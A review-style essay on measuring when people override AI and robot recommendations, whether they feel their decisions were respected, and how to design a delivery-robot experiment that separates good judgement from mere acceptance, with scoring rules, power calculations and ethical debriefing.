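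In this study, however, "compliance" means choosing an action within five minutes of the best one, whatever the advice was. After the advice stopped, there was nothing to comply with, so the later figures measure what people had learned. The results suggest that precise instructions led to better decisions at the time but less understanding afterwards, which matters if the system may become unavailable. The manuscript, under review in 2026, also contains figures that are hard to reconcile. For people given precise advice, it reports a typical loss of 18 minutes a round in one place and an average gap from perfect play of 223 minutes in another. It reports the same 223-minute gap for people without advice.

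A system that learns while people use it has to record both its recommendation and what the person did. Otherwise, when a driver takes a different route and the trip goes well, the system could wrongly credit its own recommendation. It also has to learn separately how drivers respond to advice and how long each route takes. Because it gets travel times only for routes that drivers take, a good route that everyone refuses may never be tested fairly. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri explain how existing learning algorithms could take compliance into account, but they test their method only on existing data from the charging game. They leave to future work a system that learns both drivers' responses and travel times during use.

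Drivers' compliance with route advice ranged from 40% to 70%, depending on the advice, in a 2012 study by Kerkman and colleagues cited by McLaughlin and Sinchaisri. Higher compliance would not always be better, because if a navigation app sends every driver down the same side street to avoid a jam, that street jams too. In a 2024 study by Yun and colleagues, some non-compliance left drivers as a whole better off because it kept them from crowding onto the same road. In such cases, whether a recommendation is right depends partly on how many other people follow it. Single-user experiments can't show this effect, and a log of one driver's choices can't show whether ignoring the advice was a mistake.

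## Measuring whether people feel their decisions were respected

An override rate measures what people decided, but not how they felt the system had treated them. Suppose the medicine robot recommends four o'clock to two people who both remember five. One overrides the robot by taking the tablet at five, and feels patronised when it lectures them about sticking to the schedule. The other is asked which time they want to go with, thinks it over and defers to the robot, but feels in charge. Treating overrides as a sign that people felt respected would misclassify both cases.

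Some people would rather not decide at all. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human–robot teams*, studied who should allocate the work when people and a robot share a job. The robot allocated work better than a human worker, and people preferred to cede control to it. In the 2014 conference paper of the same name, Gombolay and colleagues had hypothesized that letting workers keep part of this authority would best serve both efficiency and their willingness to work with robots. People who willingly hand over a decision are still making a choice, and a robot that took control without asking might have produced the same schedule but left the team resentful.

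Psychologists make a similar distinction between autonomy and independence. Janssen and Schadenberg (2024) explain in *A Psychological Need-Fulfillment Perspective for Designing Social Robots that Support Well-Being* that people can go along with someone else's wishes and still act autonomously. A patient who uses a robot because they want to stay active is acting more autonomously than a student who uses one because the teacher insists, although both are doing what someone suggested.

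### Four parts of perceived respect

It helps to divide perceived respect into four parts, because a robot can do well on one and badly on another.

| Part | What the user could say | How the medicine robot could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Having a real choice | "I could have said no." | It locks the pill drawer until four |
| Being heard | "It took in what I told it." | The user explains that the doctor changed the time, and it reads out the old schedule |
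| Having the choice carried out | "It did what I decided." | It agrees to five, then brings the tablet at four |
| Not being pressed again | "It let the matter rest." | It agrees to five, then repeats its reminder every ten minutes |

A single average could hide these failures. If users rate each part from 1 to 7, a robot that scores 7, 7, 7 and 1 has the same average as one that scores 5.5 on every part, but only the first has an obvious fault to fix.

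People can value a choice even if they don't use it to refuse anything. In *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2025) showed 200 people videos of a robot assisting a human coach. The robot had access to the client's activity tracker and calendar, and used them to infer things like exercise and intimate activity. In two of the four videos, it asked the client to approve or veto what it would share. The client approved everything, yet participants rated the robot's handling of private information in these videos as more appropriate and trusted the robot more. Explaining what the robot had inferred made no significant difference.

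This is good evidence that being asked matters, but Nilgar and colleagues tested only four of the eight possible combinations of features, so particular pairings of the other features could account for some of the effect. The client also never vetoed anything, so the study can't show how people feel when a robot honours or ignores a refusal.

### Questionnaires about autonomy

Most questionnaires in this area are based on *self-determination theory*, a theory of motivation that treats autonomy as a basic psychological need. It holds that people feel autonomous when they act willingly and in line with their own values. *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues, 2025) reviews 22 studies, published between 2011 and early 2024, of how robots affect people's autonomy or sense of agency. Questionnaires in these studies included statements such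 as "The service robot gives me various options and choices" and, for people who work alongside industrial robots, "I am able to choose or change the order of tasks".

Only two of the 22 studies used the same autonomy scale, and four used a single question the researchers wrote themselves. The other questionnaires covered different mixtures of choice, control, independence and being oneself, so a higher score in one study may not mean the same thing as in another.

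Many of these statements are about having a choice, which is only one part of perceived respect. A medicine robot that offered three times and then ignored the person's choice could still score well on "gives me various options and choices".

Some autonomy questionnaires also don't measure how people feel about a single decision. *Developing Computational Models of Social Assistance to Guide Socially Assistive Robots* (2019) points out that the established Inventory of Autonomous Functioning measures a lasting trait. Someone who generally feels in control of their life may still feel controlled by a robot on a particular occasion. The researchers were therefore testing a 94-item survey for people who had just received help with a task. It covered whether people felt their actions were their own, how interested they were in their own reactions, and how easily they felt controlled. A survey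 of that length might suit a laboratory, but it is too long to fill in after every tablet a person takes.

The word "autonomy" can also mislead a researcher searching for a questionnaire, because it can refer to the robot's autonomy rather than the user's. *Toward RAPS* (2024), for example, proposes a scale of how autonomous a robot seems. A robot that brings the tablet without asking might score highly on that scale but leave its user feeling that they had no say.

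### Ratings of control

Other researchers ask about the sense of agency, or how much in control people feel. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to imagine using four versions of a household robot. Participants rated each version on six questions about control, intention, free will, decision making, responsibility and how predictable the results would be. The next table gives the ratings that the researchers' statistical model predicts for someone who has not expressed trust in outside operators. The last figure follows from the model's published coefficients.

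| Version of the robot | Predicted sense of agency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The user controls all its movements | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it by demonstration, and it then acts alone | 2.5 |
| It acts alone, using the manufacturer's program | 1.5 |
| A hired professional controls it remotely | 1.4 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the user-programmed robot largely preserved the sense of agency. "Partly" would be more accurate, because the robot's rating of 2.5 is below the middle of the scale and only about halfway between the ratings for the manufacturer's robot and full user control. Still, the comparison suggests that people can feel more in control of a robot that acts alone if they decide beforehand how it should act.

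Programming may not be the whole reason, because participants were also told that they could take over the user-programmed robot with a controller if they didn't like what it was doing. The description of the manufacturer's robot included no such option and added that the robot might start tasks without a command. Participants may have valued being able to override the robot at least as much as being able to program it.

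How much control people wanted depended on the task. For fetching the mail or watering plants, they preferred the two robots that acted alone. For fetching medicine after surgery or making a snack for a child with allergies, they ranked the robot they controlled themselves first and the manufacturer's robot last. The workers may have preferred to cede control to a robot because they were dividing up tasks, where a poor allocation would be less dangerous than a mistake with medicine or allergies. Yang and colleagues' participants also only imagined the robots, and most were young women recruited at one university, so other people might want control over different tasks.

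### Intentional binding

Some researchers try to measure people's sense of agency without asking them about it. When people choose to perform an action, they tend to perceive its effect as coming sooner than it does, which researchers call *intentional binding*.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a person presses a key, hears a tone 250 milliseconds later, and judges the gap to be 190 milliseconds. When the computer produces the same sequence without them, they judge the gap to be 240 milliseconds. The 50-millisecond difference is the binding effect, and researchers take a larger difference as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

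Five of the 22 studies that Glawe and colleagues reviewed used intentional binding. In three, participants estimated the gap directly. In the other two, they reported where a moving clock hand had been, and the researchers calculated the gap from that. Two of the five studies used the estimated gap without subtracting a comparison like the one in the example, so anything else that changed how quickly time seemed to pass, such as an interesting robot, could be mistaken for a change in agency.

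Even a well-run binding test may not capture whether users feel their decisions were respected. The test needs an action with an almost immediate effect, so it can't be used when a user tells the robot at noon that they will take a tablet at five. A robot might also respond instantly when the user presses "Not now", producing strong binding, and then complain about the decision. Feeling respected depends on how the user interprets the robot's behaviour as a whole, including what it does later.

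Glawe and colleagues describe intentional binding as a measure of the immediate link between an action and its effect, before any reflection. They say researchers still need to test whether it is related to feeling autonomous. Yang and colleagues cite Bergström and colleagues, who similarly questioned in 2022 whether such indirect measures predict people's experience of using a system.

### Robot behaviour that supports autonomy

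Glawe and colleagues sort the factors in their 22 studies into five groups, including how a robot communicates, how it adapts to the user and how human it seems. They find no clear trend in any group, but some individual results are still useful for designing robots that make recommendations.

Offering people a choice does not seem to be enough to make them feel their decisions were respected. In one study, giving learners choices had no measurable effect on how they saw a companion robot. In another, children with diabetes reported more autonomy when a robot let them continue or pause an educational game, acknowledged their mood and used situations from their own lives. That robot was also designed to make the children feel competent and connected, so it is unclear which change helped. Still, choosing whether to continue probably matters more to a child than many of the choices a designer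 could add.

In a survey of people who had worked with collaborative robots, respondents on average associated help on request with more autonomy than either constant help or none. This fits the prediction in *Developing Computational Models of Social Assistance to Guide Socially Assistive Robots* that people feel most autonomous when the help matches their need. Younger respondents, however, felt more autonomous without any help.

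An experiment by Yu and colleagues on street delivery robots is especially relevant to recommendations. Pedestrians felt more in control when a robot displayed the path it was about to take, but less in control when it displayed the path it predicted they would take. They felt pressure to follow the predicted path even though nobody had told them to.

A prediction can feel like an instruction, which might be a drawback of explanations that begin with the answer a person is likely to give. If a medicine robot says "You probably think it's five," users could feel that it has already decided for them, even if the explanation that follows is useful.

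Two experiments that used intentional binding are harder to apply here. In one, people had a weaker sense of agency when a robot looked away from them than when it made eye contact. In the other, their sense of agency was about the same whether a person or a robot gave them instructions, and highest when they received none. Both tasks measured the link between a simple action and its effect, so they don't show whether eye contact makes people feel better about having their advice rejected or about rejecting someone else's.

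### Anger and threats to freedom

Researchers usually measure reactance in two parts, the perceived threat to a person's freedom and the emotion it provokes. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) measured the threat with statements such as "The message threatened my freedom to choose" and "The message tried to pressure me", and the emotion with statements such as "The message made me feel angry" and "The message made me feel irritated".

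In their online experiment, 158 people each imagined themselves in two situations. In one, for example, they had high blood pressure and had decided to eat more healthily, but now wanted fast food. They told a chatbot what they intended to do, and it tried to change their mind in one of three styles. The direct chatbot told them what they should and shouldn't do. The polite one made a gentle suggestion. The third began to make a blunt judgement and then corrected itself, for example by starting to call a television unnecessary before switching to "large".

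| | Direct | Polite | Blunt slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (1 to 7) | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise (1 to 7) | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Attention and thought (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.39 | 3.48 |
| Persuasiveness (1 to 7) | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Responses that described a change of plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |

Politeness reduced both parts of reactance and made people more willing to change their plans. Some participants resisted the direct chatbot even though they agreed with it, including one who wanted to keep watching television "just to spite the algorithm". But average anger ratings were low in every group, so even the direct chatbot annoyed most people only mildly.

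Tone may not explain the whole difference. The direct chatbot gave instructions without reasons, while some of the polite messages included a reason, such as a meal being healthier. Some participants also complained that the direct replies were too brief. A fairer test of politeness would give every chatbot the same reasons.

Cox and colleagues argue that politeness made the chatbot less engaging, since several people described the polite version as bland or scripted. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that politeness reduced reactance. The researchers didn't ask people to rate their engagement, and a low rating for surprise could mean that the chatbot did what people expected. The closest questions were whether the message grabbed people's attention and made them stop and think, and the three styles did not measurably differ on these. People might tire of a polite chatbot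 after a month of messages, which an eight-minute study can't test.

Persuasiveness is a drawback if the recommendation is wrong. The chatbot in this study always argued for the behaviour that the scenario presented as sensible. If a medicine robot had the wrong time, a polite reminder might persuade more people to take the tablet at the wrong hour and still leave them feeling well treated. A study therefore has to measure respect and appropriate reliance separately.

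Low reactance also doesn't mean people felt respected. Someone who expects very little from a robot may not be angry when it ignores them. And a robot can provoke reactance before it recommends anything. *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions* (2021) cites earlier work in which people felt more reactance towards a digital assistant when it started the conversation, as a reminder robot always does.

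### What people say in their own words

Answers to open-ended questions can clarify ambiguous ratings. One person who used Cox and colleagues' polite chatbot said its tone made them feel "in charge of my final decision". Others in the same group called it condescending or patronising, and one compared it to a parent. An average rating for the group would combine these opposing reactions.

Interviews can also reveal things that a questionnaire doesn't ask about. Some of Yang and colleagues' participants said that choosing to buy and use a robot would increase their sense of agency, because it would make them responsible for what the robot did. This is a reason to distinguish people who bought a robot from people whose family or care home chose it for them. An elderly person who never wanted the robot may find even its polite reminders disrespectful.

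Researchers then have to decide which comments count as evidence about respect. Three of the studies that Glawe and colleagues reviewed used interviews, but none reported how the researchers decided that a comment was about autonomy. If someone says a robot is "bossy", one researcher might count this as a complaint about lost choice and another as one about the robot's voice. Researchers would reduce this problem by having two people code the comments without knowing which robot each participant used, and by publishing the coding rules.

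### The missing scale

No validated scale appears to measure whether people feel a robot or AI system respected their decision. The HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction, lists more than 50 scales on subjects such as trust, workload and how human a robot seems, but none measures perceived respect or how autonomous users feel. Such a scale may exist outside the catalogue or under another name.

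Respect is one of 18 qualities in a scale of rapport, the sense of mutual understanding and connection between people or between a person and a robot. *Connection-Coordination Rapport (CCR) Scale* (Lin, Dinner and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies that tested the scale. Respondents rate how far each quality was present in an interaction. Researchers average the rating for respect with 11 others, such as warmth and excitement, and this average makes up half of the final score. If a person's rating for respect fell from 5 to 1 and nothing else changed, their rapport score would fall by only 0.17.

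The item also doesn't specify who respected whom, or for what. People can show respect to machines. For example, *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (2022) describes an Amazon Alexa setting that prompts children to say please and thank you. A user could also give a high rating because the conversation was friendly, even if the robot then ignored the user's decision.

There are better items for measuring whether people feel heard. *Tackling the Scaffolding Paradox* (2026), which is about a robot that coaches people for interviews, includes "The robot made me feel valued" and "The robot usually understands the whole of what I mean". In another item, people rate whether the robot's attitude stays the same however good or bad their ideas are. This could show whether a robot becomes colder after someone disagrees with it. But a robot that never listens might also keep the same attitude,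 so this rating can be interpreted only alongside the items on understanding.

Researchers could build a scale by combining items like these with the statements on pressure and freedom from the chatbot study. They would probably need to write new items on whether the robot carried out the decision. Nilgar and colleagues did something similar for privacy, adapting eight existing items and writing a ninth. People who rated one item highly tended to rate the others highly too, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.96 out of a possible 1. This consistency doesn't show that the items measured the intended feeling, because nine versions of "I like this robot" would also produce consistent answers. A scale of perceived respect should give a lower score when a robot ignores a refusal, even if people still like the robot.

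### After the user says no

Whether people feel their decisions were respected probably depends heavily on what a system does after they override it. The medicine robot could respond to "I'll take it at five" in at least four ways.

| Response | What the robot might say | Possible benefit | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | "Five o'clock, then." | The user gets what they decided | A user who misremembered may not notice |
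| Ask why | "Has something changed?" | The robot may learn that its record is out of date | The user may feel they have to justify themselves |
| Warn once, then comply | "That's close to your evening dose. Shall I still bring it at five?" | The user may learn something important | The user may already know it |
| Repeat the recommendation | "It's due at four. It's due at four." | A user who missed the first reminder may hear the next | The user may give in to end the argument |

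Asking users why they overrode a recommendation is more respectful if the answer can change what the system does. A user who explains that the doctor moved the dose has been heard if the robot updates its record. But if the robot stores the answer and gives the same reminder the next day, the question only got in the user's way. Hospital software that requires a reason for every override can have the same problem.

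Cox and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing these responses, because the chatbot replied to people who had just said they would go against a recommendation. But all three versions of the chatbot warned them once. None accepted the decision without comment, asked for a reason or persisted after a second refusal. The results can help designers word a warning, but they don't show how much reactance the warning itself caused.

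Some of the robot experiments varied one part of this behaviour. *Who Should I Believe?* compared a robot that repeated the disputed time with one that explained where the time came from, but did not measure perceived respect. In Babel and colleagues' lift experiment, people who wanted to go first and saw the robot enter anyway showed more reactance than those willing to give way. This suggests that people mind when a robot doesn't carry out their choice, although those who wanted to go first may have been less patient with the robot from the start.

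Another option is for the robot to state its recommendation and then tell the person the choice is theirs, as in "It's due at four, but it's up to you". Cox and colleagues cite a study by Carpenter and Pascual in which people found requests that ended with such a reminder less threatening than direct or polite ones, and were also more likely to comply. The reminder would be respectful if the robot then accepted either answer, but a designer who added it only to increase compliance would be manipulating people.

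### Respecting a choice and preventing harm

A robot that always complied would never annoy its user with a warning, but it might let them come to harm. The argument for complying is that adults are entitled to make their own decisions, including poor ones, and often know something the robot doesn't. A needless warning implies that they haven't thought about an obvious risk. One person who used the polite chatbot said its tone felt childish, as if the suggestion had never occurred to them. Warnings can also do harm. After the chatbot with the blunt slips criticised a meal, another participant felt so ashamed that they said they would probably not eat.

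The argument for a warning is that people can't properly choose a risk they don't know about. Suppose a user has forgotten taking a tablet at noon and asks a robot for another. If the robot silently hands it over, it follows the request even though the user meant to take only one dose. Telling them about the earlier dose gives them a better chance to make their own decision.

Some people also want a system to challenge them. Several of Cox and colleagues' participants liked the chatbot with the blunt slips because it held them accountable. This is easier to understand in the scenarios where the person had already resolved to eat better or cut their carbon footprint, because a warning reminded them of their own decision when a new one conflicted with it. A warning would be harder to justify if the chatbot had chosen the goal, and one participant who received the direct messages objected that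 it "had no place in pushing me to vote or not".

A warning can also make things worse when the user was right. Suppose a robot warns people after each of 100 overrides, 5 of which would have caused harm. The warnings prevent 4 of the 5 harms, but also persuade 10 of the other 95 people to abandon a correct decision. The warnings are clearly worthwhile if they prevent serious overdoses and the other mistakes only mean taking a tablet an hour early, but the robot would do better not to give them if the worst outcome in either case is a slightly dry houseplant.

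A first warning can tell the user something new. If they heard and understood it, repeating it adds no information, so it can change their mind only by wearing them down. For decisions that mainly affect the user, it therefore seems sensible for the robot to give one clear warning and then comply by default. It should speak again if the user may not have heard, if they seem confused, or if the facts have changed.

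This default is less convincing when the harm would be severe and permanent, or when someone else would suffer it. A robot told to put peanuts in the lunch of a child who is allergic to them should not comply after a single warning. It would make more sense for the robot to refuse and contact another adult than to repeat the warning. The user would probably feel less respected, but that is acceptable when it protects the child.

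When a robot adapts to individual users, it is harder to tell its warnings from pressure. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) lists manipulation and the erosion of autonomy among the risks of such robots, and suggests that a robot's physical presence may make its behaviour harder to ignore. A medicine robot might learn that one user gives in after a second reminder and another when it sounds disappointed. Each user might experience this as concern, and even rate the robot as respectful, while it got steadily better at overcoming their refusals.

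## Designing a study that can detect good and bad overrides

A single experiment can record what people decide, whether they are right and how the robot makes them feel. Suppose researchers want to know whether a delivery robot should give reasons for the routes it recommends. The robot carries parcels around a university campus, and each participant plans 20 deliveries with it. Every route has three legs: out of one building, across the campus and into another. Participants use a tablet to choose an option for each leg. They accept a recommendation by keeping all three of the robot's choices, edit it by changing one or two, and reject it by changing all three.

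A computer randomly assigns 40 people to each of two groups. Both groups see the recommended route, and one group also sees a reason, such as "East lift open, last checked Monday". A route fails if a lift or door along it is closed. Participants in both groups can look for closures on a long page of campus notices, but few will read it for every delivery.

Participants can use the date in the reason to judge when the notices are worth reading. Twelve of the 20 recommendations use today's information and are right. Eight use older information, and four of those are wrong. If an old date always meant a bad route, participants could reject every recommendation with an old date without reading the notices.

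The groups should differ in nothing else, including timing. *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (Maehigashi and Yamada, 2023) varied the wait for a robot's action from 1 to 20 seconds and found that longer waits reduced both trust and reliance. If a route with a reason took longer to load than a route alone, the delay could lower acceptance regardless of the reason's content. Both screens therefore appear equally fast, and the options unlock after ten seconds.

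Accepting and rejecting also take equal effort in this study, because each takes three taps. In many apps, people can accept with one tap but have to plan a new route if they refuse, so some accept to save work. The same robot would probably get fewer overrides in an app like that.

### Which recommendations are wrong, and when

With four wrong recommendations in 20, the robot is right 80% of the time. More errors would provide more data on how people respond to them, but would also make people warier. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, then bid for the chance to use it. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

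The timing of the errors also matters. *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* (2021) cites work by Desai and colleagues in which a robot's unreliable periods damaged trust more the earlier they came. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020), 116 people reviewed the same 40 labelled pictures of insects and similar animals, with the wrong labels either all first or all last. People who had studied entomology trusted the system less if they saw the errors first. The order made no clear difference to novices, who probably missed many of the errors. But in *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), trust in a robot that helps people bathe fell after its first errors, then almost recovered although the errors continued.

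In the delivery study, people who see the robot's reason are more likely to catch its first bad route. They may then distrust the robot and override more of its later recommendations, good and bad. A difference between the groups at the end of the session could come from that one discovery, even if nobody read a reason after it.

To limit this problem, the first four recommendations are correct, and each later block of four contains one error in a random position. Both groups get the same schedules, and no one learns until the end which parcels would have arrived on time. The researchers can also compare how the groups respond to the first error alone, before anyone has seen the robot fail, although one decision per person gives an imprecise result.

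Grouping the errors together would show how people cope when a system breaks down, whereas the delivery robot is working normally and makes occasional mistakes. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed a chess experiment in which the advice was 80% accurate for 20 trials and then 20% accurate for ten. The share of good final moves fell from 70% to 21% over the five trials after accuracy dropped, then rose to 33%.

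Finally, the researchers use five schedules, so that each delivery has a wrong recommendation for a fifth of the people in each group. If everyone got wrong recommendations on the same four deliveries, those deliveries might be harder than the rest.

### Fixing the right answer in advance

Before recruiting participants, the researchers time the robot on every route. A route counts as right if the parcel arrives by its deadline. People who know the campus then check these answers without seeing the recommendations, as three car experts did for *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*.

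Some deliveries will have several good routes. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), five specialists rated every treatment option before other physicians saw the cases. Between one and four of the 14 to 16 options in each case shared the top rating, and any of them counted as optimal. Similarly, the delivery study treats all on-time routes as equally good. The researchers drop close calls, so every late route misses its deadline by at least three minutes.

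| Robot's route | Participant's final route | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a closed lift | Still uses that lift, even if another leg has changed | Overreliance |
| Uses a closed lift | Arrives on time | Corrective override |
| Uses a closed lift | Avoids the lift but is still late | Override that didn't fix the problem |
| Arrives on time | Unchanged | Correct adherence |
| Arrives on time | Changed, still on time | Harmless edit |
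| Arrives on time | Changed, now late | Detrimental override |

Someone may change a route to keep the robot away from a quiet reading room. This is a preference, and it counts as a harmless edit as long as the parcel arrives on time. For the main analysis, harmless edits count as acceptance.

Scoring the final route also captures partial changes. When the advice was poor, physicians in the sepsis experiment who saw a single recommended treatment often chose one a step away from it, such as the same fluids with a different decision about blood-pressure drugs. These nearby choices were optimal far more often than more distant ones. Physicians in this group chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, whereas always following the recommendation would have produced an estimated 31.8%.

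Participants also need a fair chance of finding the right answer. Guo and colleagues argue that scoring people only on whether they follow correct advice doesn't separate their ability to judge how often the AI is right from their ability to choose well with the information available. The instructions for all participants therefore state that the robot is right about four times in five, and the notices list every closure.

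Stating the robot's accuracy probably won't change behaviour much. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 participants estimated whether people in photographs were over 21, then revised their estimates after an AI recommendation. Participants who knew the AI's accuracy made much the same revisions as those who did not.

### How many people to recruit

Suppose a pilot suggests that people accept about 60% of the wrong recommendations when they see no reason. With 40 people and four wrong recommendations each, each group provides 160 of these decisions. They carry less information than 160 decisions by different people, because some participants accept almost everything and others very little. The *within-person correlation* measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). If it is 0.2:

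design effect = 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6

effective trials per group = 160 / 1.6 = 100

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.19

The *design effect* is the factor by which the correlation reduces the effective sample size. The 2.8 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is real. For the study to detect its effect this reliably, the reason would have to cut acceptance of wrong routes by about 19 percentage points, from 60% to 41%. The study could easily miss a smaller but still useful improvement.

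| People per group | Wrong recommendations each | Effective trials per group | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 31 points |
| 40 | 4 | 100 | 19 points |
| 40 | 8 | 133 | 17 points |
| 80 | 4 | 200 | 14 points |
| 150 | 4 | 375 | 10 points |

Doubling the number of people helps much more than doubling the number of errors per person. Even with unlimited errors, 40 people could provide at most 200 effective trials, while 80 people provide 200 with four errors each.

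The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. Sivaraman and colleagues checked their sample size for correlations from 0.1 to 0.4, and across that range, the smallest difference the delivery study could detect would go from about 17 to 23 points. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people hardly differed in how often their decisions were correct, but they may still have differed in how often they accepted advice. This is possible because someone who accepts all advice does well when it is right and badly when it is wrong, and these results partly cancel out.

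Small studies often miss real effects. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) estimates that its experiment with 25 people had only a 41% chance of clearly supporting one of its hypotheses. Testing several hypotheses also requires more people. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on AI advice, lowered its significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125 to allow for multiple tests. The same threshold in the delivery study would raise the smallest detectable difference from 19 to 23 points, so choosing one main test is better.

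### Recording what people do and notice

For each delivery, the tablet logs when the recommendation and reason appeared, when the participant first tapped an option, every change to each leg, any visit to the notices and the final route. The log can reveal deference that isn't visible in the final route. For example, a participant might switch from the east lift to the west one, then switch back to the robot's choice. Long pauses are harder to interpret, because the participant could be checking carefully or distracted, and the group with reasons has more to read.

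Boos and colleagues require that people perceive and understand the recommendation, but the log can't show whether they did. After three randomly chosen deliveries, the screen therefore clears and participants report which lift the robot recommended. Participants who were shown reasons answer questions about them only at the end, because earlier questions would prompt them to watch the dates. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did not record whether people looked at the AI's separate verdicts, so it could not distinguish people who ignored a disagreement from people who never saw it.

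The main analysis includes people who missed the reason. Excluding them would mean comparing the most attentive members of one group with everyone in the other. A training quiz can screen out people who don't understand the task, as long as they take it before the computer assigns them to a group.

Participants answer the questions about respect after the last delivery, but before they learn which routes were late. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust was 76.5 after a robot's successful delivery and 57.0 after a scripted failure. Learning which routes were late could lower ratings of respect in the same way.

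*Adjust for Trust* (2025) asked people to rate their trust in an AI after every decision, which suits a study of how trust changes. But if the delivery study kept asking whether the robot respected people's decisions, some might override it just to assert themselves. The final questionnaire shows participants one of their own overrides to help them remember, and asks how the robot responded. The robot replies "Route saved" to every choice, so differences in its replies can't affect the ratings.

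### Separating better judgement from greater acceptance

The researchers analyse acceptance with a *mixed-effects logistic model*:

log-odds of acceptance = baseline + a × wrong + b × reason + c × (wrong × reason) + person + delivery

"Wrong" is 1 for a wrong recommendation and 0 for a right one, and "reason" is 1 for the group that sees reasons. The last two terms account for differences in acceptance between people and between deliveries. The coefficient b is the effect of seeing reasons on acceptance of right recommendations. The *interaction*, c, is how much that effect differs for wrong recommendations. If c is negative, seeing reasons has made people better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

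The next table gives invented results. It assumes that anyone who overrides a wrong route finds a good one, and anyone who overrides a good route ends up late.

| | Right routes accepted | Wrong routes accepted | All routes accepted | Parcels on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 85% | 60% | 80% | 15.2 of 20 |
| Reason makes people more accepting | 90% | 71% | 86% | 15.6 of 20 |
| Reason improves judgement | 85% | 41% | 76% | 16.0 of 20 |

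In the second row, as in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people make more correct decisions but catch fewer errors. In that row, c is about zero. In the third row, overall acceptance falls because people reject more bad routes, and c is about −0.77. A main effect of the reason on acceptance therefore can't show whether judgement improved.

The second row also shows why the model uses log-odds. The odds of acceptance rise by a factor of about 1.6 for both right and wrong routes, as they would if people had only become more willing to accept (a shift in criterion, in signal detection terms). In percentage points, acceptance rises by 5 for right routes and 11 for wrong ones, which could look like worse judgement.

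The researchers should still report both acceptance rates, because people may get better at rejecting wrong recommendations while getting worse at accepting right ones. Liu also reanalysed an experiment on judging art, in which people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42).

Comparing the two groups can't show whether the robot's advice made anyone perform worse than they would have alone. In trip-planning data that Liu reanalysed, final accuracy on cases with wrong advice ranged from 21% to 72% across conditions. But accuracy before the advice varied in much the same way, and it fell by only 1.6 percentage points on average after the advice. The delivery study therefore needs a separate group to plan the same routes without recommendations.

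### Real stakes and expert participants

Participants earn 25p for each parcel that would arrive on time, although payment may not make them better at rejecting bad advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points without stakes and 16 with them. The difference between those two drops could easily be due to chance.

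Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. Campus couriers might respond differently to the robot because they may already know which lifts are closed, so the robot's reason would tell them little. Couriers are also harder to recruit than novices. Sivaraman and colleagues recruited from lists of 1,691 physicians, offering $75 each, and 247 took part. With only 20 couriers in each group, the study could detect only differences of about 27 points or more.

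Experts may also disagree with the answer key. Without AI advice, the physicians chose a top-rated treatment in 47.1% of decisions, and together they picked an average of 7.7 different treatments per case. If couriers' choices varied as much, the researchers should check whether the couriers know about obstacles that the timed runs missed.

### Preregistration and deliberate errors

Before collecting data, the researchers *preregister* the study by publishing their hypotheses, sample size, scoring rules, exclusions and main test. Otherwise, they could see the results before deciding whether harmless edits count as acceptance.

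The main test should be two-sided, to detect harm as well as benefit. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* preregistered a one-sided test of whether explanations helped and found a significant result (p = 0.025). A two-sided test would have given p = 0.05, right at the usual threshold. A delivery robot's reasons could easily make people accept more bad routes, and a one-sided test for improvement would not detect that.

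Researchers also need ethical safeguards when they knowingly give people wrong advice. Anthis and colleagues obtained ethics approval and participants' consent before showing them deliberate AI errors, and debriefed them afterwards. In the delivery study, the consent form says that some recommendations will be wrong, but not which ones. To avoid false claims about the robot's sources, the researchers can give its software Monday's list of closures, so that "last checked Monday" is true even when the lift has since closed. The parcels are empty, so late deliveries harm nobody.

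In the debriefing, the researchers show each participant the four wrong routes and explain how they produced them. They also pay everyone in full for those four deliveries, because nobody should lose money for following advice the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Experts need an especially clear debriefing if they use similar systems at work. Otherwise, a courier could leave believing a closed lift is open, and a doctor could remember a poor treatment recommendation as a sound one.
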